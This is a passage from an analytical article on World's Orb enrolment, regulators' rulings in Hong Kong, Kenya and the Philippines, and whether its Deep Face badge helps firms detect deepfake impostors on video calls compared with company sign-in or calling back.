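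World's growth has also slowed. It had seven million verified users in October 2024 and 14 million in July 2025, but added fewer than four million in the next nine months. The Philippine privacy regulator stopped World's operations in the country during those months, which may explain part of the slowdown. Context.ph's *Altman-backed program appeals NPC ban on identity project* reports that World had enrolled millions of Filipinos since February 2025.

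Blania told Bankless that the network would need roughly 100 million users to reach critical scale. At the recent pace, that would take about 16 more years. He expected the pace to rise, because in July 2025 the company had only 200 Orbs in the United States and couldn't make them fast enough.

Low enrolment mainly makes a missing badge weaker evidence of an impostor. If impostors never get a badge and a share *p* of honest callers have one, a missing badge multiplies the odds that the caller is an impostor by 1/(1 − *p*).

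| Honest callers with a badge | A missing badge multiplies the odds of an impostor by |
|---|---|
| 0.2%, about the verified share of humanity | 1.002 |
| 40% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 98% | 50 |

In a call between strangers, a missing badge is weak evidence of an impostor until nearly everyone has enrolled. Blania said that even after the first integrations with platforms such as X and Reddit, it would take time to reach 10 to 40% of their users. If 40% of humanity enrolled, World would have more than three billion users, but a missing badge still wouldn't double the odds that a stranger was an impostor.

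A company with 300 employees reaches 98% enrolment when 294 of them enrol. If one call in 10,000 came from an impostor, about one in 200 calls without a badge would then come from an impostor. That risk justifies a second check but not an accusation.

At the 2025 privacy summit, Blania said that technology like World's "only really matters" if it is widely adopted, IAPP reported. This is true of the register, but a firm can get most of the benefit of Deep Face on internal calls if only its own staff adopt it. The objection about reach therefore applies mainly to World's larger scheme and to using Deep Face with outsiders. Within a firm, the difficulty is getting almost every employee to agree to an Orb scan.

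### What three authorities found

Authorities in Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines have all ruled against the way World enrols people. None of them ruled on Deep Face.

Ada Chung, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, sent staff on ten covert visits to six Worldcoin sites in December 2023 and January 2024, and later searched all six under warrants. Worldcoin confirmed that it had scanned 8,302 people there. *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong*, her office's (PCPD's) findings of 22 May 2024, says that the privacy notice and consent form weren't available in Chinese, and that operators neither explained the risks nor checked ages. Worldcoin could keep images for up to ten years to train AI models. Chung ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to stop scanning the public's faces and irises in Hong Kong. Nothing in the later coverage cited here suggests that scanning has resumed.

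In Kenya, the Katiba Institute and four other organisations took World's companies to the High Court. Lady Justice Aburili Roselyne ruled on 5 May 2025 that the companies had collected biometric data without valid registration or a proper assessment of the risks. Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) records that local agents often accepted the terms on users' behalf. The judge found that consent given in exchange for cryptocurrency had not been free, specific or informed. She gave the companies seven days to erase the data under official supervision.

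Her ban on further collection applies only to scanning without an adequate risk assessment, with consent induced by the cryptocurrency or, for three of the companies, without registration. World could in principle return to Kenya if it met those conditions. Kenya's data protection office has since confirmed that the companies erased the data from the 2023 enrolment, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*.

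The Philippine National Privacy Commission's order, dated 23 September 2025 and made public in October, requires Tools for Humanity to stop Orb scans, withdraw the World App from the country's app stores and stop transferring data it has already collected. BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* goes through the 66-page order. Users received a 29-page privacy notice immediately before the scan, and one said in an affidavit that they registered only because they were promised money. The commission also found that Tools for Humanity had given no technical proof that the Orb deletes biometric data within seconds.

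Ryuji Wolf, World's local operator, called the order a "surprising reversal" after a change in the commission's leadership. He said the company had complied with the law and would ask the commission to reconsider. Torpey still listed the order in October 2026 and mentioned no reversal of it.

Two of the authorities also made a weaker argument. Chung reasoned that the operators could already see that participants were human, so World didn't need face and iris images to establish it. The Philippine commission made a similar point about physical presence. World is right to reply, as Wolf did, that it verifies *unique* humans. An operator can't see whether the person in front of the Orb enrolled in another city last month, and the purpose of the iris code is to detect that.

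The uniqueness check doesn't use the face photograph, but the photograph now has a clear purpose in Deep Face. Deep Face adds no such purpose for the iris scan, which it never uses on a call.

### Blania on privacy and payment

Blania's defence concerns what happens to the data after the scan. He told Bankless that the Orb splits each iris code into pieces and sends them to separate institutions, among them Berkeley, a German university and the software company Nethermind. The institutions have to work together to make a comparison, and none holds a whole code. He spoke of four parties and said he would like fifty. In its statement to Forrester, World mentioned three parties, none of which is World or Tools for Humanity.

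The Bankless hosts also asked what Blania could hand over if a government agency demanded everything about a user. He said the company could supply the user's transaction history and some records of app use, but not biometrics or a list of where the person had used a World ID, because those stay on the phone.

If the system works as Blania describes, it greatly reduces the harm that a single break-in or court order could do. Security doesn't resolve the findings on consent, because people can agree to a very secure system without understanding it. Blania's own estimate that more than half of users sign up for the token, worth about $50 at the time, supports the regulators' premise that money was driving enrolment. He said this had always been the plan and would probably continue for another year.

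Payment alone doesn't invalidate consent. Volunteers in medical trials are often paid, and $50 matters much less to a podcast host in America than to the people the Kenyan judgment describes as "desperate and poor Kenyans". The failures to explain the terms are more damaging to World. A person who can't read the form, or whose agent has already accepted the terms, hasn't given informed consent, regardless of payment.

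Blania was also too optimistic about the regulators when he told Bankless in July 2025 that their inquiries had either ended well or soon would. The Kenyan court had ordered the deletion two months earlier, and the Philippine order came two months later.

### An Orb in the office

According to Torpey, World's sales deck for Deep Face starts with an Orb at the employer's office, so that "any employee can verify their World ID". In that setting, the pressure to enrol would come more from the employer than from the token.

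The word "can" suggests a choice that employees may not have in practice. If a bank turns on the Deep Face waiting room for its treasury calls, an employee who refuses the scan can't join meetings their work depends on, and may reasonably worry about telling a manager they refuse. In Kenya, a dispute over biometrics at work has already reached court. *Kenya Union of Journalists v Kenya Broadcasting Corporation*, published by Kenya Law, concerns an attendance system that the union argued was introduced by the broadcaster without the consent of the people it covered.

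The Kenyan ruling on World suggests two further questions for an employer. The judge held that people must consent separately to each use of their data, and must know that they can withdraw. An office Orb combines two uses of an employee's data, a face photograph for Zoom and an iris code in a worldwide register, and the second has no obvious connection with the job. If the employee later leaves the bank, the iris code stays in the register unless World deletes it. Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by Global Identity Platform*, a law firm's summary that doesn't name World, reports that the Philippine commission found no mechanism to ensure deletion after someone withdraws consent.

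An employer could make consent much freer by offering another way to verify, with no penalty for choosing it, but that would weaken the check. If one employee in five declined the scan, a missing badge would multiply the odds of an impostor by five, compared with 50 under near-universal enrolment. The employer would have to make sure that the alternative also left a visible sign on the call.

The Next Web expects employers to differ on whether to accept the legal and reputational risk. It suggests that a Wall Street trading desk with a $100 million deal might accept it, but a European public body almost certainly won't.

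### What a company could do instead

Forrester's doubts are about the Orb, and not all of them apply to video calls. For example, it warns that alcohol can make iris scans less accurate, but a caller using Deep Face takes a selfie. Its point about cost does apply to calls. Forrester argues that identity products on ordinary phones already test whether a live person is present, and that customers have traditionally been unwilling to pay for extra hardware. World replied that more than half of the world's population lacks an ID that a computer can verify. The lack of such IDs is a serious problem for a global register, but it hardly affects a bank that is checking its own staff.

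Forrester also doubts that the Orb is secure, and cites a Samsung phone whose iris scanner was fooled by a photograph and a contact lens. World lists defences that the phone lacked, including thermal sensors and tamper monitoring. Blania told Bankless that the token had turned the Orb into a "multi-billion dollar bug bounty", and that many people had attacked it without a meaningful breach. This is respectable evidence that the Orb is secure, since a successful attacker could have collected tokens, but it is much weaker evidence that Deep Face is, because an impostor on a call would attack the phone rather than the Orb.

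Matt Moynahan, chief executive of Farid's detection company, GetReal Security, objects to Deep Face itself. He says in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* that World's system "was not built for the enterprise". He says it depends on special hardware and a single biometric, and checks users at only one point in time. He also says companies face different threats than a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens.

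Moynahan sells a competing approach, and part of his criticism doesn't apply to Deep Face. How a teenager was enrolled in Nairobi doesn't affect the photograph that an office Orb takes of a treasurer. Deep Face also requires the enrolled phone, so a matching face isn't enough. World replied that its new protocol lets companies replace compromised keys, recover lost credentials and confirm that the same human is present throughout a session. The first two features are useful to an IT department, and the third would address his complaint about timing, but the Zoom badge can remain for hours or weeks after the check.

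Many companies already have a way to identify people in meetings. Okta, which sells sign-in systems to businesses, offers one for Zoom's end-to-end encrypted meetings. Participants sign in through their employer, with a second factor if the employer requires it, and a blue shield appears beside their name. Anyone in the meeting can hover over the shield to see the participant's verified work email address and company domain. Okta is also World's partner on tools that show that a human approved an AI system's action.

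| Safeguard | What it shows | How an impostor could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Company sign-in | The caller controls a named work account | Steal the account or use a signed-in computer |
| Deep Face | The caller's face matches an Orb enrolment | Fool the camera of the enrolled phone |
| Calling back on a known number | Whoever answers that number confirms the request | Take over the number, or hope that nobody calls |

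Company sign-in shows a participant's name, which a World ID doesn't. It would probably have exposed the fake colleagues in the Arup meeting, unless the fraudsters had also broken into the real employees' accounts. Deep Face would help in that case, because a thief with the finance chief's password still wouldn't have the chief's face or phone, so a bank could sensibly use both.

Calling back, as Farid advises, is cheaper than either, and it works with a client who hasn't verified with an Orb. If a bank's payment system blocks large transfers until a second employee has called back, Deep Face adds little protection to those transfers. It could help more on calls where nobody is asking for money. For example, an impostor in a meeting about an unannounced merger could learn confidential details before anyone has a reason to call back.
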